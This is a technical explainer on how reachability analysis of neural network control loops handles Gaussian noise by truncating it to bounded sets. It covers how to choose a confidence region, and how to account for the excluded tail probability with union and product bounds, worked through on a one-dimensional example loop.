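# Truncating Gaussian noise in reachability analysis of neural control loops, and accounting for the excluded probability

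## Why reachability analysis needs bounded noise

A neural control loop is a dynamical system controlled by a neural network. At each step, the network takes the current state, or a measurement of it, and computes the next command. A drone's network, for example, might compute motor thrust from position and speed. Reachability analysis is a method for proving that such a loop stays safe. It computes a set that contains every state the loop can be in at each step, and checks that the set contains no forbidden state. One calculation covers infinitely many trajectories, which simulation cannot do.

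Reachability analysis works with sets of finite size, but engineers often model wind, sensor error and actuator jitter as Gaussian noise, which has no largest value. They therefore usually truncate the noise, and then have to account for the probability that it falls outside the bounds.

### Reachable sets and the verification test

In discrete time the loop moves in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to a horizon N:

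x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t, with u_t = π(x_t).

Here x_t is the state, a list of n numbers such as positions and speeds. The network π computes the control input u_t, the function f describes the physics, and w_t is the noise in step t. Suppose for now that w_t can take any value in a bounded set W, with nothing known about which values are likely. The reachable set R_t consists of all states the loop can be in at step t, over every allowed initial state and noise value. It starts as the set of initial states and grows by the rule

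R_{t+1} = { f(x, π(x)) + w : x in R_t, w in W }.

The loop is safe up to the horizon exactly when R_t contains no unsafe state at any step t ≤ N.

Computing R_t exactly would require following infinitely many trajectories, as Liu, Jafarpour and Chen note in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024). Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simple set (often a box) guaranteed to contain R_t. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe set at any step, neither does R_t, and the tool returns "verified". If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie in a part of the over-approximation that no trajectory reaches.

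The network is usually the hardest part of each step to analyze. Bound propagation works through it layer by layer, computing guaranteed bounds on each layer's output from bounds on its input. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x − 1), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Bound propagation then uses that range to bound the next layer's output.

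Plain intervals do not record that all neurons depend on the same input, so methods such as CROWN use linear bounds instead. For an input z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 lies above the ReLU, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below it. Combining such lines through the layers gives an upper and a lower linear function of the original input. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes the standard approach, in which set-based methods propagate the sets of inputs and disturbances, and CROWN computes the linear bounds on the controller's output. According to the same paper, the resulting sets become very conservative as networks grow.

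The straight-line bounds on the ReLU need a finite input range. On the range from −a to a, the upper line is (z + a)/2, which lies a/2 above the ReLU at z = 0. This gap grows without limit as a increases, and no upper line exists when the range is infinite in both directions.

### Bounded perturbations in current verifiers

Two verifiers from a Stanford group show how noise enters such a tool in practice. The group uses the name "neural feedback systems" for neural control loops. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, define the possible successors of a state x as all values of

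x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε) · h, with ε in E,

where F is the uncontrolled motion, h is the length of a time step and E is the perturbation set. E carries no probabilities: a value either belongs to it or does not. To get the next box, the forward analysis minimises and maximises each coordinate of the successor while ε ranges over E. If ε could be any real number, the minimum would be minus infinity and the maximum plus infinity.

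FABRIC also works backwards from the unsafe set. It over-approximates the states from which at least one allowed perturbation leads into that set, and checks that the forward and backward sets do not overlap. Combining the two directions can be faster than forward analysis alone. For the largest controller of a unicycle model of a car, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds, while two runs that combined both directions, one for reaching the goal and one for avoiding the unsafe set, took 793 seconds in total. Backward analysis also needs bounded noise. If ε can take any value, a single step can lead from any state into the unsafe set, so the backward set is the whole space as well.

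*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a verifier, CLIPPER, that unrolls all the steps into one large computation. The inputs are the initial state and one perturbation per step, and CLIPPER starts from a hyperrectangle (a box in many dimensions) over all of them. It propagates linear bounds through the unrolled loop. Where the bounds are too loose to decide whether the specification holds, it splits the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each separately, a procedure known as branch and bound. In a test on 12 instances from a 2025 verification competition, CLIPPER certified six of the eight whose specifications hold and was inconclusive on the other two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre.

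The noise in these experiments is small. The only nonzero perturbation set that either paper lists for its competition benchmarks is for the unicycle, whose speed equation includes a term ε within ±10⁻⁴. With a time step of 0.2, that shifts the speed by at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ per step. Akinwande and colleagues also test CLIPPER on an emergency braking system in which a generative network replaces the camera. The network's four latent variables change at every control step, but even there the verifier is given a bounded range of ±0.01 for each variable. The experiments show that current tools accept bounded noise, but they are weak evidence of how well the tools handle the much wider noise sets that truncating a Gaussian tends to produce.

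### An example loop, and what Gaussian noise does to it

A loop small enough to solve by hand makes the difficulty concrete. Its state is a single number, and it obeys

x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5u_t + w_t, with u_t = ReLU(−x_t) − ReLU(x_t).

The noise values w_t are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.1. The loop starts at x_0 = 0, runs for N = 50 steps, and is safe while |x_t| ≤ 0.6.

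The controller is a genuine neural network with two hidden neurons, yet it computes something very simple. If x is zero or positive, then ReLU(−x) = 0 and ReLU(x) = x, so u = −x. If x is negative, then ReLU(−x) = −x and ReLU(x) = 0, so again u = −x. Substituting this into the loop gives

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t.

Each step halves the state and adds fresh noise. After t steps, the state is w_{t−1} + 0.5w_{t−2} + 0.25w_{t−3} and so on down to the first noise value. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, here with mean 0 and variance (4/3)σ²(1 − 4^{−t}). The standard deviation of the state rises from 0.1 after one step to about 0.115 after a few more, and stays there. Because the distribution of the state is known exactly, the true failure probability can be calculated and compared with any method's bound, so the same loop serves as the example throughout.

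Without noise, the loop sits at 0 for ever, every reachable set is the single point 0, and the test passes. With Gaussian noise, the first reachable set is

R_1 = { 0 + w : w any real number },

which is the entire real line. It contains 0.7 and every other unsafe state, so the test fails at the first step. The size of σ makes no difference: with σ = 10⁻⁹ the set is still the whole line, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere.

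The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. For any controller, f(x, π(x)) is a finite point, and adding a vector that can take any value makes the reachable set the whole space. (If the noise acts on only some coordinates, the reachable set after one step is unbounded in those directions.) Liu and colleagues give the example x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t, whose reachable set under Gaussian noise is all of n-dimensional space. The problem also occurs in continuous time. Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, point out that a state driven by pure Brownian motion can be anywhere after any positive time.

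Better tools would not help, because even the exact reachable set fails the test. This result is correct in the worst-case sense, since the first noise value can exceed 0.6 in magnitude. Such a value is more than six standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but a calculation that uses only sets cannot represent this probability.

### Bounding the failure probability instead

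The useful question under Gaussian noise is how likely a failure is. The failure probability is the probability that the loop enters the unsafe set at any step up to the horizon N, and the task is to prove an upper bound on it that fits within a risk budget δ. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, put the requirement as

P(x_t is in the safe set for all t ≤ N) ≥ 1 − δ,

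which must hold for every allowed initial state and, where the loop also has a bounded disturbance of unknown statistics, for every course that disturbance can take.

A bound is sound if it is never below the true failure probability under the stated noise model. It is tight if it is also close to that probability. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since 1 is a sound bound for every loop.

The position of "for all t" in the requirement matters because many results in this field concern one time step. The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, for example, defines a probabilistic reachable set at time t as a set that contains x_t with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee applies to a step chosen in advance, and it allows different runs to fail at different steps.

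Suppose a loop has a 1% chance of being outside its safe set at each of 50 steps. If the same runs are outside at every step, 1% of runs fail. If the steps are independent, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of runs fail. In the worst case, where no run is outside more than once, 50% fail. The per-step probability can therefore understate the probability of failure over the whole trajectory by a factor of up to 50.

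Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their earlier bounds certify safety only at a single time step. In discrete time, the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities) extends such bounds to the whole trajectory, although Liu and colleagues caution that the result can be conservative over long horizons.

Once the standard deviation of the state in the example loop has settled at 0.115, the limit of 0.6 is 5.2 standard deviations away, and the probability of being outside it at any one step is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. Adding the exact probabilities for all 50 steps, including the smaller ones at the start, gives 9.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 48 times the probability for a single late step. This sum counts a run twice if it is outside at two steps. However, the controller halves the state, so a run that is outside at one step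 has only about a 0.2% chance of being outside at the next. The true failure probability is therefore also 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ to two digits, or roughly one run in 100,000. Simulation could estimate it, but about a million runs would yield only ten failures on average.

Truncation extracts a bound of this kind from an ordinary set-based verifier:

The analyst chooses a bounded region for the noise, often a confidence region that holds a chosen share of its probability. In the example loop, the region is the interval from −κσ to κσ. The analyst then calculates the tail mass p(κ), the probability that the noise falls outside the region in one step, and runs the verifier for N steps with the region as the perturbation set. If the loop passes, every run that fails within those N steps must contain at least one noise value from outside the region, so the failure probability is at most N · p(κ).

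Liu and colleagues describe replacing stochastic noise with a bounded input as a prevalent approach, but warn that it can give conservative results when the required probability of safety is high and the time period is long. The example loop, with 50 steps and a failure probability near 10⁻⁵, is small enough to show how conservative the results can be.

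## Choosing a bounded region for the noise

The example loop has one noise value per step, so the region is an interval and the analyst chooses its two ends. Most control loops have several sources of noise, such as gusts along three axes and errors in several sensors. The noise w is then a vector of n numbers, and the analyst must choose the shape of the region as well as its size.

*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) defines a confidence region as any set that contains the random vector with at least a stated probability. For truncation, that probability is 1 − p, where p is the tail mass. Many sets qualify; for a single Gaussian value and p = 0.001, the intervals from −3.29σ to 3.29σ and from −3.1σ to 4σ are both confidence regions. The symmetric interval is the shortest, but the off-centre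 one may be better in a loop where only large negative noise is dangerous.

### The Gaussian ellipsoid

A mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ describe a Gaussian vector completely. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how the coordinates vary together. Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2017), in *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods*, derive a region for such noise by whitening it, which means writing it as

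w = μ + Σ^{1/2}η,

where the n coordinates of η are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of η depends only on its length, so the natural region is a ball of some radius R. The squared length η₁² + … + η_n² follows the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. If F_n is the cumulative distribution function of that distribution, the ball has mass F_n(R²), and the required radius is given by

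R² = F_n^{−1}(1 − p).

Mapping the ball back to the original coordinates turns it into an ellipsoid:

W = { w : (w − μ)ᵀ Σ^{−1} (w − μ) ≤ R² }.

This ellipsoid extends in every direction to R standard deviations of the noise in that direction, so R serves as the truncation level κ. For n = 2, the tail mass is exactly e^{−R²/2}, and p = 0.001 gives R = √(2 ln 1000) ≈ 3.72. For other n, any statistics library can compute the quantile.

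A fixed radius excludes more of the noise as n grows:

| Noise coordinates n | Tail mass outside radius 3 | Radius for mass 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 3.29 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.72 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 4.30 |
| 6 | 17.4% | 4.74 |
| 12 | 70.3% | 5.74 |

The rule that three standard deviations cover nearly all of the probability holds only in one dimension. Each coordinate adds 1 to the squared length on average, so a typical noise vector in 12 dimensions has a length of about √12 ≈ 3.5 and lies outside a ball of radius 3.

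The dimension n should equal the number of independent noise sources, which may be smaller than the number of states. If wind disturbs only three of a drone's 12 states, the analyst whitens the noise in those three and uses n = 3.

A wrong n can make the region hold much less probability than intended. Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2018), in *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, treat a spacecraft docking problem with noise in four coordinates. They want the noise to stay inside the region for all five steps with probability 0.8, which requires a probability of 0.956 per step. They print R² = 6.26, which is the quantile for two degrees of freedom. Four degrees of freedom require 9.82, so the noise stays inside the printed ellipsoid with probability only 0.82 for one step and 0.37 for all five. Gleason and colleagues state that they used boxes in this example,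 so the error may not have affected their published result.

### Boxes, and the cost of boxing an ellipsoid

Many verifiers, including those from the Stanford group, take the noise set as a box. If the coordinates of the noise are independent, the probability that all of them stay within their intervals is the product of the individual probabilities. Each interval therefore needs a mass of

(1 − p)^{1/n}.

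For n = 6 and p = 0.001, each interval contains its coordinate with probability 0.99983 and extends 3.76 standard deviations to either side of the mean. For the same p, the half-width grows slowly with dimension, from 3.29 standard deviations for one coordinate to 3.93 for twelve.

At n = 6, the box of half-width 3.76 and the ball of radius 4.74 hold the same probability mass, but neither contains the other. The ball extends further along each axis, while the box extends further towards its corners, which lie about 9.2 (3.76 × √6) from the centre. The box has about three times the volume of the ball.

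When a tool needs boxes, enclosing the ellipsoid in a box gives a larger region than computing the box directly. The smallest box around the ball has a half-width of 4.74, making it 26% wider in every coordinate than the directly computed box, with four times the volume. It excludes only 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the noise, so an analyst who still adds 0.001 per step to the failure probability overstates the tail mass by a factor of nearly 80. Recomputing the tail mass for the larger box corrects this, but the tool still has to verify the loop for much larger noise than the budget requires.

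Bound propagation has a related weakness, even in tools that nominally accept balls. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SDP-CROWN* that the standard method encloses the ball in a box when it constructs its linear bounds on the network. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, so the bounds can be looser by the same factor. Their verifier, SDP-CROWN, constructs the bounds on the ball itself and adds only one parameter per layer. On an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons, it reached a verified accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of its lines.

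The gain in a control loop is likely to be smaller. The images in that test have 3,072 input values, so √n is about 55, whereas six noise coordinates give a factor of at most about 2.4. Correlated noise also needs extra care because it produces a tilted ellipsoid, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes SDP-CROWN's input sets as axis-aligned ellipsoids.

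### Correlated coordinates

The product formula fails when the coordinates are correlated. The simplest remedy is a union bound over coordinates. If each coordinate has an interval with tail mass p/n, the probability that any of them leaves its interval is at most p, whatever the correlation. When p is small, these intervals are barely wider than those for independent coordinates. For n = 6 and p = 0.001, the half-widths differ only in the fourth decimal place.

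However, a union-bound box includes combinations of values that the correlation makes very unlikely. The alternative is to whiten the noise, choose a box for η, and map it back. Suppose two noise coordinates have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. With p = 0.001, the union bound gives a square of half-width 3.48. Whitening along the principal directions of the noise gives a tilted rectangle with 44% of the square's area. Its half-width is 4.80 along the diagonal on which both coordinates rise together and 1.10 across it.

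This advantage disappears if the tool needs a box in the original coordinates, because the smallest such box around the rectangle has a half-width of 4.17. To keep it, the analyst can rewrite the loop with η as the perturbation:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + μ + Σ^{1/2}η_t.

The tool then receives an ordinary box for η_t, and the matrix Σ^{1/2} becomes part of the dynamics. Linear bounds like those CROWN computes pass through a matrix multiplication without loss. The same rewriting turns a tilted ellipsoid into a ball.

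For noise that isn't Gaussian, or for a region of some other shape, a numerical search can replace the formulas. Gleason and colleagues (2018) fix the shape of a polytope (a region with flat faces), enlarge it until it contains enough probability, and then refine the scale by bisection. This only requires computing the probability that the noise falls in the polytope. The result is a valid confidence region, though not necessarily the smallest possible polytope.

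Their experiments also show how the region's shape affects computing time. On a chain of integrators, a system in which each state is the integral of the next, their method handled up to six dimensions with a single box for the noise, but only four with a polytope that approximated the ellipsoid from 200 random directions. The bottleneck was converting between a list of a polytope's faces and a list of its corners. Bound propagation does not need this conversion, so these limits do not carry over directly to neural verifiers.

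### Why the smallest region is not always the best

Gleason and colleagues recommended in 2017 that the region contain zero and have the least possible volume. For Gaussian noise, the smallest region that holds a given probability is an ellipsoid. Its surface is a contour of constant density, so replacing any part of the inside with an equal volume from outside lowers the probability.

Volume treats all directions alike, however, and a control loop does not. Suppose the noise has six independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, and only the first can push the loop towards the unsafe set. The ball allows values of that coordinate up to 4.74, and the box with equal sides allows 3.76. A lopsided box does better. If the other five intervals extend to ±6, they use up only about 10⁻⁸ of the tail mass between them, which leaves almost all of p = 0.001 for the first coordinate. Its interval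 can then end at ±3.29. This box has 28 times the volume of the ball, yet it exposes the loop to the least dangerous noise. (The wide intervals are not always harmless. If those coordinates feed the network, they widen the input ranges of its neurons and loosen the ReLU bounds.)

The ranking changes if the danger comes from all six coordinates adding together. The ball lets their sum reach 4.74 standard deviations, and the box with equal sides lets it reach 9.22, because the box has a corner in the direction where all six coordinates are equal. A region that limits the sum directly needs to allow only 3.29.

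The dynamics determine which direction of noise is dangerous, and that direction can change with the time horizon. One test case of Gleason and colleagues is a double integrator, whose state is a position and a velocity, with a time step of 0.25. Position noise shifts the position once, while velocity noise shifts the position by a quarter of the noise's size at every later step until the controller corrects it. After eight such steps without correction, velocity noise has moved the position twice as far as position noise of the same size. A region that restricts position noise tightly and velocity noise loosely would suit a horizon of one step but could be a poor choice for a longer one.

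An analyst who cannot tell in advance which region is best can try several. In their 2018 paper, Gleason and colleagues prove that if each region has the required mass, an initial state that passes with any one of them meets the required probability of safety. They therefore take the union of the sets of initial states that pass. For linear systems with convex constraints and suitable noise, they can also take the convex hull of this union. Trying several regions requires no correction like those used for repeated statistical tests, because each attempt is a complete proof. However, it takes more computing time. With one centred and two off-centre boxes, the method reached only four dimensions on the chain of integrators, compared with six for a single box.

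The choice of region matters less when the noise is small compared with the safe set. Gleason and colleagues compared their truncation method with dynamic programming on the double integrator, with a safe limit of 1 for both states, a horizon of five steps and a required probability of 0.8. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.071, the truncation set had a radius of 0.18 and the truncation result was visibly conservative. When the standard deviation was 0.0032, the radius was 0.008 and the two methods gave nearly the same result.

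### From a confidence region to a guarantee about a network

Fazlyab and colleagues described early on how a confidence region gives a probabilistic guarantee for a neural network. If the network maps every point of the region W into a safe set S, the output lies in S with probability at least 1 − p. This is the same reasoning as for truncation, applied to a single pass through the network.

Any set-based verifier can check that the network maps W into S. Fazlyab and colleagues do it with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. They replace each neuron's equation y = ReLU(x) by the relations

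y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy,

together with inequalities that link pairs of neurons in the same layer. They then search for the smallest ellipsoid that provably contains every output for inputs in W. A confidence ellipsoid for the input thus yields a confidence ellipsoid for the output, with the same probability.

Fazlyab and colleagues demonstrate their method on small networks with random weights, two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. The input is Gaussian with variances 1 and 2, and its 95% ellipsoid has R² = 5.99. They plot the computed output ellipsoids against 10,000 sampled outputs. The guarantee covers a single pass through the network. They leave the closed loop, where new noise enters at every step, to future work.

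### When only the mean and covariance are known

Engineers often know the variance of a disturbance but have little evidence that it is Gaussian. For that case, Fazlyab and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality. The squared length of the whitened noise has mean n under any distribution with the given covariance. A non-negative quantity with mean n exceeds n/p with probability at most p, so the ellipsoid with

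R² = n/p

is a confidence region of probability at least 1 − p.

This generality requires a far larger region. At p = 0.001, the Chebyshev radius in one dimension is 31.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.29 for a Gaussian. In six dimensions it is 77.5, compared with 4.74, and the ellipsoid has about 19 million times the volume. In the example loop, the Chebyshev interval is ±3.16, more than five times the safe limit of 0.6, whereas the Gaussian interval is ±0.33. The gap widens as p shrinks. At p = 10⁻⁶ in six dimensions, the Gaussian radius is only 6.19, while the Chebyshev radius is 2,449.

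Kishida (2025) explains in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* why the region is so large. The worst distribution with a given mean and covariance concentrates its mass at two distances from the mean. For n = 6 and p = 0.001, it places 99.9% of its mass at the mean and spreads the other 0.1% over a surface 77.5 standard deviations away. A physical disturbance is unlikely to have this distribution, but the mean and covariance alone cannot rule it out.

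The Chebyshev ellipsoid also bounds the average squared size of the noise in the tail. Kishida proves that it is the same as the ellipsoid obtained from the worst-case conditional value at risk, where conditional value at risk is the average outcome in the worst fraction p of cases. For n = 6 and p = 0.001, the squared whitened length averages at most 6,000 over the worst 0.1% of cases, under every distribution with the given mean and covariance. Kishida's formulation extends to polytopes, which can be used when an ellipsoid is the wrong shape.

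Realistic heavy-tailed noise falls between the two extremes. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to standard deviation 1, needs an interval of ±7.5 to hold 99.9% of its mass. That is more than twice the Gaussian interval but less than a quarter of the Chebyshev one. If an analyst assumes that such noise is Gaussian and truncates it at ±3.29, the noise falls outside the interval with probability 1.1% per step, about eleven times the assumed 0.1%. The verifier's proof still holds for noise inside the interval, but the bound on the failure probability is no longer sound.

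## Adding the excluded noise to the failure probability

The confidence region W applies to a single noise value, but a run of N steps contains N noise values. The bound N · p(κ) comes from treating a run as a failure whenever any of these values falls outside W.

### The accounting inequality

Let F be the event that the loop enters the unsafe set at some step up to N, and let A be the event that all the noise values w_0, …, w_{N−1} lie in W. The proof takes four lines:

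1. P(F) = P(F and A) + P(F and not A), because in every run A either happens or does not.
2. P(F and not A) ≤ P(not A), because the runs that fail with some noise outside W are a subset of all the runs with some noise outside W.
3. P(F and A) = 0 if the verifier passes the loop. The over-approximation contains every state that noise from W can produce, and none of those states is unsafe.
4. P(not A) ≤ N · p by the union bound, because at least one of the N values must leave W, and each does so with probability p.

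Together they give

P(F) ≤ N · p.

In the example loop, noise within ±3σ can push the state no further than 0.3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.6, which is exactly the safe limit, so the loop passes at κ = 3. A Gaussian value falls outside ±3σ with probability 0.0027, so over 50 steps the failure probability is at most 50 × 0.0027 = 0.135.

The true failure probability is 9.8 × 10⁻⁶, about 14,000 times smaller. Nearly all of this gap comes from line 2. About one run in eight contains a noise value beyond 3σ, but only about one in 13,000 of those runs fails. For instance, a single value of 3.1σ moves the state from 0 to 0.31, barely halfway to the limit.

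Only line 3 involves the neural network, and that line uses no probabilities, so if the analyst changes the noise model, the verifier's result still holds and only p needs recomputing. For the rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the probability of noise outside ±3σ is 1.4%, so the bound becomes 0.69 instead of 0.135.

### Sum or product

When the noise values are independent, line 4 can use the exact probability that at least one of them leaves W:

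P(F) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For κ = 3 and N = 50, the product formula gives 0.126, compared with 0.135 from the union bound. The difference shrinks quickly as the risk falls. When N · p is 0.01, the product formula gives 0.00995. Neither formula helps much when the risk is large. At κ = 2, the union bound is 2.3, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1, and the product formula gives 0.90.

The union bound requires only the marginal probability that the noise leaves W at each step, so it holds under any dependence over time, such as gusts that last several steps. The product formula requires either independence or a bound of p on the probability that the next value leaves W, given that all earlier values were in W. Multiplying the N conditional probabilities of staying in W then shows that the noise stays in W for all N steps with probability at least (1 − p)^N.

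Without such a condition, the product formula can give too low a probability. If no run contained more than one outlier, the probability of an outlier in a run would be the full 0.135. Persistent noise usually has the opposite effect. If a gust kept the same value for the whole run, the probability would be only 0.0027, and both formulas would overstate it about fifty-fold. For noise that is jointly Gaussian over time with mean zero, the product formula is never too low, whatever the correlation, provided W is convex and symmetric about zero. This follows from the Gaussian correlation inequality, which Thomas Royen proved in 2014.

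To guarantee safety with probability β, W must contain the noise at each step with probability at least β^{1/N} under the product formula, or 1 − (1 − β)/N under the union bound. For β = 0.99 and N = 50, these give κ = 3.718 and κ = 3.719, respectively. Because the difference is so small, the union bound is the sensible default unless independence is certain.

Longer horizons need only slightly larger regions, because Gaussian tails shrink quickly. Keeping the bound at 0.135 takes κ = 3.00 for 50 steps, 3.64 for 500 and 4.20 for 5,000. The region must be larger if the analyst knows only that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with a stated variance. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) derives a truncation radius for such noise by dividing a total risk δ equally among the N steps. In one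 dimension, with δ = 0.01 and N = 50, its formula gives 4.29 standard deviations, compared with 3.72 for noise known to be Gaussian.

### The same rule in stochastic reachability

The rule β^{1/N} comes from the 2017 paper by Gleason and colleagues on a slightly different problem. The problem is to find the set of initial states from which some controller can keep a system safe and bring it to a target after N steps with probability at least β. Computing this set exactly requires dynamic programming, which works backwards in time over a grid of states and takes too much computation in more than a few dimensions.

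Theorem 4 of Gleason and colleagues gives a worst-case condition that is sufficient for a high probability of success. Suppose the N noise values are independent and each lies in W with probability β^{1/N}. If some controller succeeds from an initial state against every noise sequence in W, then some controller succeeds from that state with probability at least β under the full noise. The proof splits the probability of success into runs with all noise in W and runs with some noise outside it. Runs of the first kind always succeed and have total probability (β^{1/N})^N = β. The proof drops the contribution of the second kind, which cannot be negative. This is the accounting inequality written in terms of success instead of failure.

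The theorem is about whether a controller exists, so it does not certify any particular neural network. A network may fail from a state where a better controller would succeed. The argument still applies if the analyst fixes the network first and checks that it succeeds against all noise in W. Gleason and colleagues need a separate theorem to show that the best worst-case controller can be a well-behaved function of the current state, since otherwise its probability of success might not be defined. A ReLU network is already a continuous function, so the argument for a fixed network does not need that theorem.

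In the double-integrator comparison with the larger noise, Gleason and colleagues also varied the horizon from one to five steps, keeping β = 0.8. The set of initial states from truncation was closest to the dynamic programming set at one step and became more conservative with every added step. This is partly because the mass required per step rises from 0.8 at one step to 0.956 at five, which increases the radius of the truncation set from 0.127 to 0.177. The worst-case noise also acts five times instead of once, each time in the most harmful direction.

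In return, truncation was faster, taking 0.98 seconds, while dynamic programming took 8.16 seconds on a 41 × 41 grid and 59.76 seconds on an 82 × 82 grid. For the spacecraft docking problem, which has four states, truncation took 14.5 seconds for five steps, and Gleason and colleagues considered dynamic programming too demanding to run for comparison. The backward sets are easy to compute for both systems because they are linear, but not for a loop that contains a neural network.

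### Initial states, sensors and errors in the noise model

Other unbounded quantities enter the inequality in the same way as the process noise. If the initial state is Gaussian, the analyst cuts its distribution to a bounded set of initial states, with tail mass p_0. If the network acts on noisy measurements, the analyst also cuts the sensor noise, with tail mass p_v per measurement. The event A now requires all of these quantities to stay inside their regions, and the union bound gives

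P(F) ≤ p_0 + N · p_w + N · p_v,

where p_w is the tail mass of the process noise. The initial state counts once, because the loop draws it only once. The sum holds even if the sensor errors depend on the wind.

With p_0 = 0.001 and both kinds of noise cut at three standard deviations, the total over 50 steps is 0.271. The verifier must also pass the loop with all these errors acting together. The example loop could not pass at κ = 3 with any sensor noise added, because the process noise alone takes the state to the limit.

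An error in the noise model adds another term to the failure bound. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the real noise is within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the assumed Gaussian, its tail mass can be as high as 0.0037 instead of 0.0027, and the bound for 50 steps rises from 0.135 to 0.185. Changing κ does not remove this extra 0.05. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber–Physical Systems Under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) has the same limit when it uses simulated trajectories to make guarantees about a real system. If the distributions of simulated and real trajectories may differ by a given total variation distance, the method cannot certify a failure probability below that distance.

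### Replacing a sum of risks with a joint score

The same work by Hashemi and colleagues also shows how serious a drawback a long sum of risks can be. Their method needs no equations for the system. It trains a neural network to predict the whole trajectory from the initial state, computes the set of trajectories that this network can predict, and widens the set to allow for prediction errors. A statistical technique called conformal inference determines how much to widen it. The analyst measures the prediction error on m fresh trajectories, sorts the errors, and takes the one with rank (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The error on a new trajectory from the same distribution is then at most this value with probability at least 1 − ε.

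An earlier version of the method applied this separately to each of the n state coordinates at each of the K time steps and combined the results with a union bound. The risk allowed for each component is then only ε/(nK), which Hashemi and colleagues criticise as conservative. A drone with 12 states over 50 steps has 600 components, so with ε = 0.05 each is allowed a risk of 1 in 12,000. With fewer than 11,999 trajectories, the required rank exceeds m and no bound exists. Even with 11,999, the bound for each component is the largest error observed.

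Their replacement is a single score for the whole trajectory:

R = max(α_1R_1, α_2R_2, …, α_{nK}R_{nK}).

Here R_j is the absolute prediction error in component j, and the positive weights α_j put errors in different units on a common scale. If R is at most R\*, then every R_j is at most R\*/α_j. One quantile of R therefore covers the entire trajectory, without a union bound. For ε = 0.05, 19 trajectories are enough for a bound, although a larger sample makes it more stable.

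The joint score still produces a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) tightens this box with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the errors vary most. The result is a tilted box, like the one that whitening produces for correlated noise.

A joint score tightens the bound much less for truncation than for prediction errors. The natural score for truncation is the largest noise value in the run, in standard deviations, and for independent noise its distribution gives exactly the product formula. In the example loop, the bound would fall only from 0.135 to 0.126. The gain is small because independent outliers seldom share a run when p is small, so the union bound counts few runs twice. Prediction errors tend to occur together. A model that is wrong at step 20 is probably also wrong at step 21,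 so a sum over components counts the same bad trajectory many times. Truncation is conservative mainly because it treats every run with an outlier as a failure, and adding up the tail masses differently does not change that.

### Errors that make the claim unsound

Some analyses leave out the tail and report that the loop is "verified at three sigma". Rober, Mahesh and colleagues (2023) come close to this in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances*. They compute reachable sets on board a robotic boat, using recent data to estimate the mean and covariance of the disturbance from wind and currents. Their tool requires bounded inputs, so they cut the Gaussian at γ standard deviations. For γ = 3, they write, "we assume all samples fall within three standard deviations of the mean".

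Their theorem is stated correctly for a Gaussian truncated at γ standard deviations, but the disturbance in their system model is an ordinary Gaussian, and no term in the result accounts for the probability of values beyond γ. In a loop that runs ten steps per second, a single Gaussian noise source produces a value beyond three standard deviations about every 37 seconds on average. A certificate that assumes such values never occur therefore does not bound the failure probability.

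One possible defence is that real disturbances have limits. As *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) points out, engineers commonly use Gaussians for quantities they know to be bounded. If the physical limit is known, the analyst can use it as W and set the tail mass to zero. But three standard deviations of a fitted Gaussian is not a physical limit, because an actuator that can produce an error of 5σ will sometimes exceed 3σ.

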